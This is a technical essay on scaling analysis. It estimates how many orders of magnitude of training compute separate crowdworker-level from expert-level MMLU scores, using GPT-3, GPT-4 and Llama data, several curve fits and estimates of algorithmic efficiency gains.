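Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored about the same. Patel and Nishball say this and other large models failed to move beyond GPT-4 because their architecture was inferior. The exam's faulty questions may be another reason, since they leave little room for improvement above 90%. Scores also depend on test conditions. Meta reported 85.2% for the model before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), 87.3% after it, and 88.6% when the tuned model could write out its reasoning first. These results span 3.4 points, which is as large as the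 gap between GPT-4 and the expert estimate.

GPT-3.5 scores roughly midway between GPT-3 and GPT-4, where another data point from the same developer would be most useful. But OpenAI never disclosed GPT-3.5's training compute, and the name covered a series of models.

### The raw count

By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute than GPT-3. The gap would be 1.7 to 1.9 OOMs at the utilisation rates Epoch AI considers typical, and 1.5 to 2.1 OOMs if the estimate were off by a factor of two in either direction. OpenAI reportedly aimed for a factor of 100, which is 2 OOMs. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the GPT-4 figure.

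The 1.8 OOMs separate GPT-3, which scores above the crowdworkers, from GPT-4, which scores just below the expert estimate. The two models cover only 42.5 of the 55.3 points between those human scores, so 1.8 OOMs, taken at face value, is an underestimate of the compute gap between crowdworker and expert scores for models of this kind.

With better human scores, the bias can be in the opposite direction. GPT-3 scored well below the 57.2% average of Bowman's attentive non-specialists. Gopher scored slightly above them at 60.0%, and GPT-4 was at expert level if the corrected expert score of about 85% is right. GPT-4 used 1.6 OOMs more training compute than Gopher. However, this comparison mixes two developers' methods, and Chinchilla scored well above the non-specialists with nearly the same compute as Gopher.

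### Where GPT-3 passed the crowdworkers

The crowdworkers' 34.5% falls between the scores of the largest of the three smaller GPT-3 models and the full-sized model, so a GPT-3 model of some intermediate size would have matched them. Estimating that size more precisely requires a fitted curve, and even the range depends on how large the smaller models were.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the models through OpenAI's API, a paid service that at the time offered four versions called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. They gave the sizes as 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. But OpenAI had not announced which sizes it was serving, and EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, later tried to work them out by running the four versions on several standard tests and comparing the results with those OpenAI had published for each size of GPT-3.

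Curie closely matched the 6.7-billion-parameter model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, both had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the right word) of 4.00, while the 13-billion-parameter model had 3.56. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Curie scored 68.5%, against 67.4% for the 6.7-billion model and 70.9% for the 13-billion one. Ada matched a model with 350 million parameters, and Babbage matched one with 1.3 billion. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive, "not ironclad", partly because OpenAI was probably still adjusting the models behind the API.

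OpenAI's documentation also supports EleutherAI's sizes, which are very probably right. In *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an OpenAI page that pairs Curie with the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Babbage with one of about 1 billion. The user was puzzled because a research paper had given the same larger sizes as Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI described the pairs only as the "most proximate" matches, but it probably would not have paired Curie with the 6.7-billion model if Curie had 13 billion parameters.

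Correcting the model sizes moves the lower end of the bracket from 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^22. GPT-3 models then pass the crowdworkers at up to 1.4 OOMs less compute than the full-sized GPT-3, instead of up to 1.1. Adding the 1.8 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4 puts the gap between the crowdworkers and GPT-4 at 1.8 to 3.2 OOMs, compared with 1.8 to 3.0 under the original size labels. The correction therefore raises the upper estimate by about 0.2 OOMs, which is far less than the uncertainty from the width of the bracket.

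DeepMind's models, whose sizes are known, support a similar lower end. Wei and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average across MMLU's subjects, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. The smaller models' scores don't help narrow this range, because a score of 25% doesn't show how close a model is to rising above chance. A model may still be learning while it scores at that level. On six tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark, Wei and colleagues found that models' predictions of the right answers improved steadily even while their scores stayed close to guessing.

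### UnifiedQA

The bracket also holds only for models trained and tested in the way GPT-3 was. UnifiedQA, the T5 model with additional question-answering training, beat GPT-3 with about a tenth of its compute, and its smaller versions make the point more strongly. The one with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, practically the same as GPT-3, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* puts the training compute of the underlying T5 model at 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thirty-fifth of GPT-3's. The smallest, with 60 million parameters and 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, scored 29.3%, which is better than any of the three smaller GPT-3 models. (These figures leave out the compute for the additional training.)

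Practice at answering questions probably explains part of the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, similar additional training, which included some of MMLU's own practice questions. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 32.4%, while the larger Curie, without such training, stayed near 25%. Prompts with only five examples may therefore have understated small models' knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute the advantage partly to the larger body of text on which Google had trained T5.

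However, additional training did not make up for a weak model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 extra professional law questions, and it scored 32.8% in that subject. Training it first on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score only to 36.1%.

UnifiedQA passed the crowdworkers' 34.5% between its 60-million and 3-billion-parameter versions, which took 1.8 × 10^20 and 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP to train. That whole range is below the bracket for GPT-3, which begins at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4 used between 3.4 and 5.1 orders of magnitude more training compute than UnifiedQA needed to pass the crowdworkers.

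## Fitting a curve between the human levels

The 1.8 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4 cover only part of the distance between the crowdworker and expert scores, but a fitted curve can be used to estimate the full distance. The S-curve that forecasters usually choose puts the two levels about 2.7 OOMs apart when it passes through GPT-3 and GPT-4. The same kind of curve gives 2.4, 2.9 and 5.4 OOMs when fitted to three generations of Meta's Llama models. The estimates differ mainly because scores climb quickly once they leave chance level and then approach the ceiling more slowly than the curve does.

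### The shape of the curve

Exam scores plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis can't follow a straight line for long, because random guessing gets about 25% and no model can score above 100%. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) expected three phases. At first, a model does no better than guessing. Then its score rises faster and faster as it learns rules of thumb that work on some questions. Finally, progress slows as the score approaches the highest achievable level.

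The logistic curve has this shape, and a simple transformation turns it into a straight line. For a chance-corrected score q, the logit is

logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

It is 0 when q is 0.5, about 2.2 when q is 0.9 and about −2.2 when q is 0.1. If scores follow a logistic curve in log compute, then

logit(q) = b × (log10 C − m)

where C is training compute, b is the number of logits that each OOM adds, and m is the value of log10 C at which q reaches 0.5. On MMLU that midpoint is a raw score of 62.5%.

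If b is 1.42, the value derived later from GPT-3 and GPT-4, ten times the compute multiplies the odds, q / (1 − q), by e^1.42, or about 4.1. A model at the midpoint would go from 62.5% to about 85%. Another tenfold increase would take it only to about 96%, because it would already be earning most of the available marks.

Near the top, each OOM in the formula divides the remaining errors by a constant factor. This is a power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues found for loss, and Finnveden argues for it on the grounds that test errors should shrink in step with loss. Near the bottom, each OOM multiplies q by the same factor. There is less reason to believe this second part, and no reason the two factors should be equal.

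Developers use S-curves too. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast benchmark scores in two steps. It first fitted a straight line relating log compute to the log-probability that a model gives the correct answer, using small models trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It then fitted an S-curve relating that log-probability to the share of correct answers, also using the larger Llama 2 models, presumably because the small ones provide little data on the upper part of the curve.

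### GPT-3 and GPT-4

The calculation needs four logits.

| | Raw score | Chance-corrected score q | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 0.127 | −1.93 |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 0.252 | −1.09 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 0.819 | 1.51 |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 0.864 | 1.85 |

The two human levels are 1.85 + 1.93 = 3.78 logits apart. The two models are 2.60 logits and 1.83 OOMs apart, a slope of 2.60 / 1.83 = 1.42 logits per OOM. At that rate, the human range spans 3.78 / 1.42, or about 2.7 OOMs.

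The curve also gives the compute at which a model would match each human level. The crowdworkers score 0.84 logits below GPT-3, which is equivalent to 0.59 OOMs less compute, or about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The experts score 0.34 logits above GPT-4, which is equivalent to 0.24 OOMs more compute, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 used half or twice the estimated compute, the distance between crowdworkers and experts would be 2.2 or 3.1 OOMs, respectively.

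Some questions are faulty, so the highest attainable score is probably nearer 95% than 100%. With a 95% ceiling, q becomes (score − 25) / 70. The gap between the human levels widens to 4.37 logits, but the gaps between models widen too, which raises the rate to 1.62 logits per OOM. The human levels are still 2.7 OOMs of compute apart, now from 9 × 10^22 to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Changing the human scores has a much larger effect. Bowman's attentive non-specialists scored 57.2%, only 1.67 logits below an expert score corrected to 85%. At GPT-3 and GPT-4's rate, that gap is 1.2 OOMs of training compute.

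A line through two points always fits perfectly, so I checked the curve roughly against other models. It predicts about 66% for PaLM, which scored 69.3%, and 28% for Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which scored 26.0%. But it predicts just under 50% for Gopher and Chinchilla, both from a different developer, which scored 60.0% and 67.6%. Those errors of about 11 and 18 points are a large part of the human range.

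### The Llama families

Models from a single family share most of their training recipe, which removes some of this noise. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for four models that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens each. By the usual rule, their training compute runs from 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter model to 8.4 × 10^23 for the 70-billion-parameter model, exactly one OOM. The scores are 45.3%, 54.8%, 62.6% and 68.9%. The best-fitting line through the logits of these scores rises by 1.28 per OOM, so the human range spans about 2.9 OOMs, from 1.3 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both ends are lower than GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply.

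Touvron and colleagues also give scores for the four first-generation Llama models. The smallest, trained with 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP, scored 35.1%. This is almost exactly the crowdworker level, which makes it the closest thing to a direct measurement of the lower end. Across the four models, scores rise by 1.58 logits per OOM of compute, which makes the range between the human levels 2.4 OOMs.

Llama 3 gives a very different result. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B at 66.5% with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Llama 3 70B at 79.2% with 6.3 × 10^24. Meta trained both on 15 trillion tokens. Fitting only these two models gives a human range of 4.8 OOMs. Adding Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 85.2% before instruction tuning, raises the figure to 5.4.

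| Models in the fit | OOMs they cover | Logits per OOM | Human range, 34.5% to 89.8% | Same, with a 95% ceiling | From 57.2% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 2.7 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
| Llama 1 (four models) | 1.1 | 1.58 | 2.4 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 1.1 OOMs |
| Llama 2 (four models) | 1.0 | 1.28 | 2.9 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (three models) | 1.7 | 0.69 | 5.4 OOMs | 5.2 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |

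The Llama 3 models all score between 66% and 85%, so their line describes only the upper part of the curve. If extended downwards, the line reaches the crowdworker level at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is only enough compute to train a model with six million parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The extended line therefore implies that this model would outscore Curie by eight points, which is implausible for a model so small.

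A straight line fits poorly because the logit of the score doesn't rise at a constant rate with compute. In Llama 2, it rises by 2.1 per order of magnitude of compute between the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, but only by about 1.0 and 1.1 over the next two steps. In Llama 3, the rate is 0.8 between the two smaller models and 0.6 between the two larger ones. A line fitted to a family with low scores therefore gives a smaller compute gap between the human levels than one fitted to a family with high scores.

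A lower ceiling doesn't remove the problem. The three Llama 3 scores fit a logistic curve almost perfectly if it levels off at about 91%, but the expert estimate is then so close to the ceiling that the human range is still 5.6 OOMs. Later models have also scored above that ceiling.

A better estimate uses each family only where it has data. Llama 1 goes from about 35% to 63% in 1.1 OOMs, and Llama 3 goes from 66% to 85% in 1.7. The gap from 63% to 66% adds 0.2 OOMs, and continuing to 89.8% at the most recent rate adds 0.8, for a total of nearly 4 OOMs. The same method gives about 2.2 OOMs from 57.2% to 85%. The method assumes that Meta's improvements between the two generations reduced the compute needed for every score by the same factor, which may not be true.

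A further correction would lengthen these distances. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) converts each model's compute to the least that could have produced the same loss, because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on more text than is efficient. Llama 3.1 405B needs almost no correction, since Meta's scaling law recommended 402 billion parameters for its compute budget. According to the scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla, a larger model trained on less text could have matched the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with about half the compute. The correction moves the small model to the left on the chart, which flattens the line and raises the Llama 3 estimate from 5.4 to about 6.2 OOMs.

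### Where the curve begins and ends

The distance from chance to the crowdworker level depends on which score counts as above chance, because a logistic curve approaches 25% but never reaches it. At the rate from GPT-3 and GPT-4, the crowdworkers are 1.7 OOMs above a model that scores 26%, 2.2 OOMs above one that scores 25.5% and 3.3 OOMs above one that scores 25.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the margin over 25% adds another 1.6 OOMs.

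The lowest score statistically distinguishable from chance can serve as a starting point, but it is arbitrary because it depends on the number of questions. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, luck moves a guesser's score by about 0.4 points, so a score of roughly 25.7% is distinguishable from chance. Reaching the crowdworkers' score takes 1.9 OOMs more training compute than reaching that one. With four times as many questions, a margin half as large would be detectable, which would widen the gap by about half an OOM without any change in the models or the people.

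Actual scores near chance are also erratic. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* lists a 560-million-parameter version of the open model BLOOM at 24.2%, which has no logit because q is negative. Phi-1.5 used almost the same training compute, about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and scored 43.9%, the same as GPT-3. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Touvron and colleagues give 26.8% for MPT and 26.2% for Falcon, while Llama 1 scored 35.1%. The compute a model family needs to score above chance evidently depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

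The compute estimate for the expert level is uncertain for different reasons. The expert score is partly a guess, and the curve is flattest there, so a small change in the score changes the estimate a lot. If the true expert score could be anywhere from 85% to 93%, the compute needed would vary by a factor of about four with a 100% ceiling and about 12 with a 95% ceiling. The choice of model family matters just as much. The estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from Llama 2, about 4 × 10^25 from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 1.5 × 10^26 from Llama 3.

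The table's estimates for the interval from 57.2% to 85% differ by 1.3 OOMs, compared with 3.0 for the wider interval, because the narrower interval lies in the steep middle of the curve, where models have scored. Even so, its longest estimate in OOMs is more than twice its shortest.

### Finnveden's forecasts

People have been extrapolating curves like these since GPT-3 appeared, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. Finnveden's original post used OpenAI's reported results for eight sizes of GPT-3 on benchmarks in 11 categories, from translation to arithmetic, which did not include MMLU. Finnveden rescaled each score so that guessing gave 0 and the best possible performance gave 1, setting the maximum about 5% above human performance where a human score existed.

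The horizontal axis was loss instead of compute. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which Finnveden considered more than was efficient for the small ones, so their compute didn't show what an efficient model could do. Finnveden then used a scaling law to convert loss into the compute an efficient model would need.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred the S-curves as a middle estimate. Near-optimal performance seemed at least 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute beyond GPT-3. Finnveden thought it more likely than not after 5 to 6 OOMs of plain scaling, or perhaps one OOM less with better software. GPT-3 was already well above chance on most of the benchmarks, so these distances don't measure the gap between human levels. They do show that, on an S-curve, the last gains before a ceiling can take several OOMs of compute.

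Google's PaLM was the first test of the trend. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that PaLM's average performance was almost exactly on the trend, although SuperGLUE was above its curve and the question-answering, sentence-completion and pronoun tasks were below theirs. Finnveden considered this slightly disappointing, because two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend fitted to GPT-3. Finnveden also wrote that the choice of S-curves "was never that well-motivated".

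In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, after switching to the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts faster progress for the same compute. Google had not disclosed PaLM-2's compute, so Finnveden used a range of 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on a press leak. PaLM-2's average score was close enough to the trend that the comparison could not show which end of the range was right. GPT-4 could be compared on only four benchmarks. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading questions that require arithmetic, and as expected on everyday common sense. Again, the average was on the trend and Finnveden would have expected somewhat better performance.

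Two successful forecasts of average performance across benchmarks are evidence that S-curves extrapolate reasonably well over one or two orders of magnitude. They are weaker evidence about any single exam, since the forecasts were too high for some benchmarks and too low for others. Progress can also be slow near the top of the curve. In Finnveden's reading of the 2023 graphs, 90% of maximum performance was about 1 order of magnitude away, and 95% was about 3.

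### Fits to thousands of models

A far larger dataset supports the general shape of the curve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new evaluations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked what score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after any instruction tuning or other further training.

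Their curve follows the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the average. They avoided the maximum because single models can be misleading. One model derived from Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark where the next best derivative of the same base model got 36%. Unlike the calculations above, their S-curve has a floor and a ceiling that the data determine:

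98th-percentile score = floor + height / (1 + e^−(a + b × log10 C))

At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 56.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 42.4% on GPQA, the graduate-level science exam.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the curve stays the same over time. They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the curve hasn't changed, 98% of the new models should fall below the old one. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the old curve.

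This test is fairly lenient, since even a flat line that ignores compute missed the target share by only 3.6 percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. The S-curve missed by 2.2 points and a more flexible curve by 2.4. The test also covers a short period, with less than a year between the first and last cut-off dates. Over the whole dataset, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%, though much of that rise may reflect longer training, which also takes more compute.

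There are also fewer independent data points than models, because most of the models are modified copies of a few base models, and all copies of one base model share the same pre-training compute. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 of the models in the four periods. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the 98th-percentile curve on MMLU-Pro, so hundreds of copies add little information about how scores depend on compute.

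For closed models, Zhang and colleagues used GPQA results from Epoch AI. The S-curve fitted about as well as the more flexible curve, and GPQA scores clearly rose with compute, while scores on two mathematics tests did not. If Epoch AI inferred any of the compute figures from benchmark scores, the GPQA fit is partly circular. In an older set of results, MMLU was the only one of six tests on which more compute still clearly helped in the later periods, which makes it unusually well suited to this kind of curve.

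A curve that fits past models well can still predict new ones poorly. Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models, fitted S-curves to the older ones' scores, and used the curves to predict the newer ones' scores on the same six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues studied. For the best models, the typical error was 12 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from compute and 12.5 when they used release date instead. The most accurate method used release date to predict a combined measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the score. Its error was about 8 points, although there were few leading models to test it on.

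If MMLU predictions were typically off by that much, the compute estimates for the crowdworker and expert levels would each be off by about an OOM, because the curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4 rises by only about 12 points per OOM at those levels.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Part of the inaccuracy comes from the exam format. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a smooth quantity becomes erratic. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including every MMLU subject, and recorded results for each question.

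The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. The tester then keeps only the probabilities of the available options and rescales them to add up to 1. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. The initial probability depends only on the right answer, but the rescaled probability and the final score also depend on the wrong ones.

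Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. To predict the score, you therefore also have to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect by correlating compute with the score on each question. When they used the logarithm of the initial probability, about 90% of the questions in a grade-school science set had a correlation above 0.75. When they rescaled the probability to the available options, only about 40% did, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change whether an answer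 is marked right, with no opposite shift elsewhere to cancel it.

They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. This may help explain why the smaller GPT-3 models stayed at chance while their loss improved. A model that is learning what a plausible answer looks like gives more probability to all four options, but its score rises only when the right option becomes more probable than the others.

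The result applies most directly to the bottom of the curve. The largest model in the Pythia family, one of the five, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 models with that much compute were still close to guessing on MMLU, and a score that barely changes can't correlate strongly with anything. The wrong options should matter less near the expert level, because there a model puts more than half of its probability on the right answer for most questions, and no other option can then have a higher probability.

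### Curves with a break

A more basic objection is that the logistic curve is the wrong curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose power laws whose slope changes at one or more points, which they call breaks. For an exam on which models start at chance and then improve, the version with one break is

error = a + b × (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here a is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, and a + b is the error from guessing. The break is at compute d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Well past the break, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−c).

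The logistic curve is the special case in which c × f equals 1, which ties how fast scores rise from chance to how fast they approach the ceiling. Without that condition, scores can rise quickly from chance and then approach the ceiling slowly, as the Llama scores do. Between the two largest Llama 3 models, the remaining error falls in proportion to about C^(−0.19), where C is training compute. If that rate continues, the family would reach 89.8% at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4 × 10^26 with a 95% ceiling. Both figures are roughly ten times the estimate from the curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4.

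Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four other formulas by fitting each to smaller training runs and predicting the results of larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 75% of 20 language tasks. A formula that includes the logistic curve as a special case was the most accurate on none, but its error was often close to the broken power law's. Ten of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, the collection of language tests that Wei and colleagues also used. On two of those ten, the formula that includes the logistic curve had a smaller error than the broken power law, and on five more its error was less than a fifth larger. The comparison varied the amount of training data, not compute, so it is only indirect evidence about compute and MMLU.

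Even with the ceiling and the chance score fixed, a curve with one break has three unknown constants. Llama 3 supplies only three models, so the curve would pass through all of them whether or not it was right. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from formulas like these are inherently uncertain, which is a reason not to quote a single best-fitting number. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a formula in which several quantities can vary at once. It would suit comparing the Llama models, which differ in size but share a token count, with models whose developers increased both together, but it requires even more data.

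Even the right formula can't predict a break in a curve from results that all come before it. Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. MMLU had the same problem in 2020, when only the largest GPT-3 model scored above chance. That one score wasn't enough to predict how steeply scores would rise or how slowly they would level off.

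## Physical compute and effective compute

OpenAI used about 67 times as much training compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It also changed its training recipe (the architecture, data and methods) during the nearly three years between the two models, as developers across the field learned to get more out of each operation. The 1.8 OOMs measure the increase in compute used, but not how much more OpenAI would have needed to match GPT-4 with GPT-3's recipe.

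Effective compute is the usual name for that second amount: the training compute that an older recipe would have needed for the same performance. On a logarithmic scale the two parts add up:

effective distance = physical distance + log10(efficiency gain)

The efficiency gain is the factor by which the newer recipe cuts the compute needed for a given performance. If the gain is 10, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 2.8 OOMs apart in effective compute, instead of 1.8 in raw compute. Davidson's takeoff distances are in effective compute, so they can't be compared directly with the raw 1.8.

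### Chinchilla and GPT-3

DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March 2022, shows how far the two amounts can differ. DeepMind's compute budget for it was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.8 times what GPT-3 took, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9%. (Wei and colleagues list a slightly lower 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP.)

Nobody scaled up GPT-3's recipe until it reached 67.6%, so the compute it would have needed has to be estimated. GPT-3's score is 1.36 logits below 67.6%, and Meta's first two Llama families gained 1.58 and 1.28 logits for each tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, GPT-3's recipe would have needed 7 to 12 times GPT-3's compute. DeepMind reached 67.6% with 1.8 times GPT-3's compute, so its recipe was about 4 to 6 times as efficient on this exam. Over the 22 months between the two papers, that is an efficiency gain of 2.1 to 2.7 times a year.

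Chinchilla's best-known change, training a smaller model on more text, explains only part of its 1.36-logit gain over GPT-3. Gopher, which used the same compute as Chinchilla but the older balance of model size and text, had already gained 0.96 logits over GPT-3. Gopher's compute advantage over GPT-3 accounts for about two-fifths of that 0.96, and the rest presumably came from DeepMind's choice of text and other details of training.

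The slope of the line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 would be wrong to use here, because some of the rise along that line comes from better training methods. The estimate of 2.7 OOMs between crowdworkers and experts relies on the same line, so it is a distance in physical compute for developers who keep improving their methods as they scale. The figure of nearly 4 OOMs from joining the Llama families together is closer to a distance in effective compute, because it adds up ranges of compute within which the methods hardly changed.

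### Measuring the efficiency gain

A company with good records can calculate its efficiency gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. The company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It extends the scaling curve of its 2025 recipe to estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the new model. If the estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

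Outsiders don't have those curves, so they infer the gain from published results for many different models. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with loss. They collected results for over 400 models on three standard bodies of text, published between 2012 and 2023, and could use 231 of them. They started from DeepMind's scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

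N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and estimated how fast their contribution had to grow to fit the data.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.1 months. Pooling the versions they tried gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Their headline figure is roughly eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The interval corresponds to gains from less than 1.5 times a year to more than 100, although they are sceptical of the fast end.

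The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. No pair of models in the data shows an efficiency gain anywhere near that large. Early researchers didn't train old designs at modern scale, so there is no direct comparison to confirm the figure.

A low loss is also not the same thing as a high exam score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress on tests instead. Since no single test stays useful for long, they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks including MMLU, in one formula:

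score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even models that never took the same test. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The next step separates compute from methods. Within a family of models that share a recipe, capability should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute F:

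C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Averaged over three Llama families, k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

That central figure is much less solid than it looks, because it depends on which family supplies the slope.

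| Llama family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k produces a high estimated rate of progress, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods have to explain more of the observed improvement. Llama 3 also had the flattest slope on MMLU. The Rosetta Stone paper has no explanation for the low value and treats it with suspicion, but finds no strong reason to drop it. Correcting for Meta's heavy training of the small models would make the slope even flatter. Without Llama 3.1, the estimate would be 4 or 5 times a year, not far from the older study's 2.8.

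Some of the remaining difference may be real. The older study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. The newer one includes reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to later stages of training, and it finds that the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so the date is only suggestive. If the speed-up was real, a rate estimated partly from later years is too high for the interval between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

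A third method is to train the old and new recipes side by side. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

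This is the cleanest of the three designs and gives the lowest rate. But Patel and Han could only afford runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and many improvements help only at large scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han add that better model designs also stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use more compute, and that this may be their main value. A measure of how much compute a recipe saves would largely leave out this benefit.

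The efficiency gain between two recipes also depends on the scale of the comparison. Davidson's imaginary company could instead test its 2026 recipe on only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5 rather than 3.3.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

About 2.8 years passed between the GPT-3 paper and the announcement of GPT-4. Adding the efficiency gains from that period to the 1.8 OOMs of physical compute gives the distances below.

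| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Effective distance | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | bottom of the Rosetta Stone range | 1.8 OOMs | 67 |
| 2.8× | halving every eight months | 3.1 OOMs | 1,200 |
| 6× | Rosetta Stone central estimate | 4.0 OOMs | 10,000 |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 slope | 5.5 OOMs | 300,000 |
| 50× | top of the Rosetta Stone range | 6.6 OOMs | 4 million |

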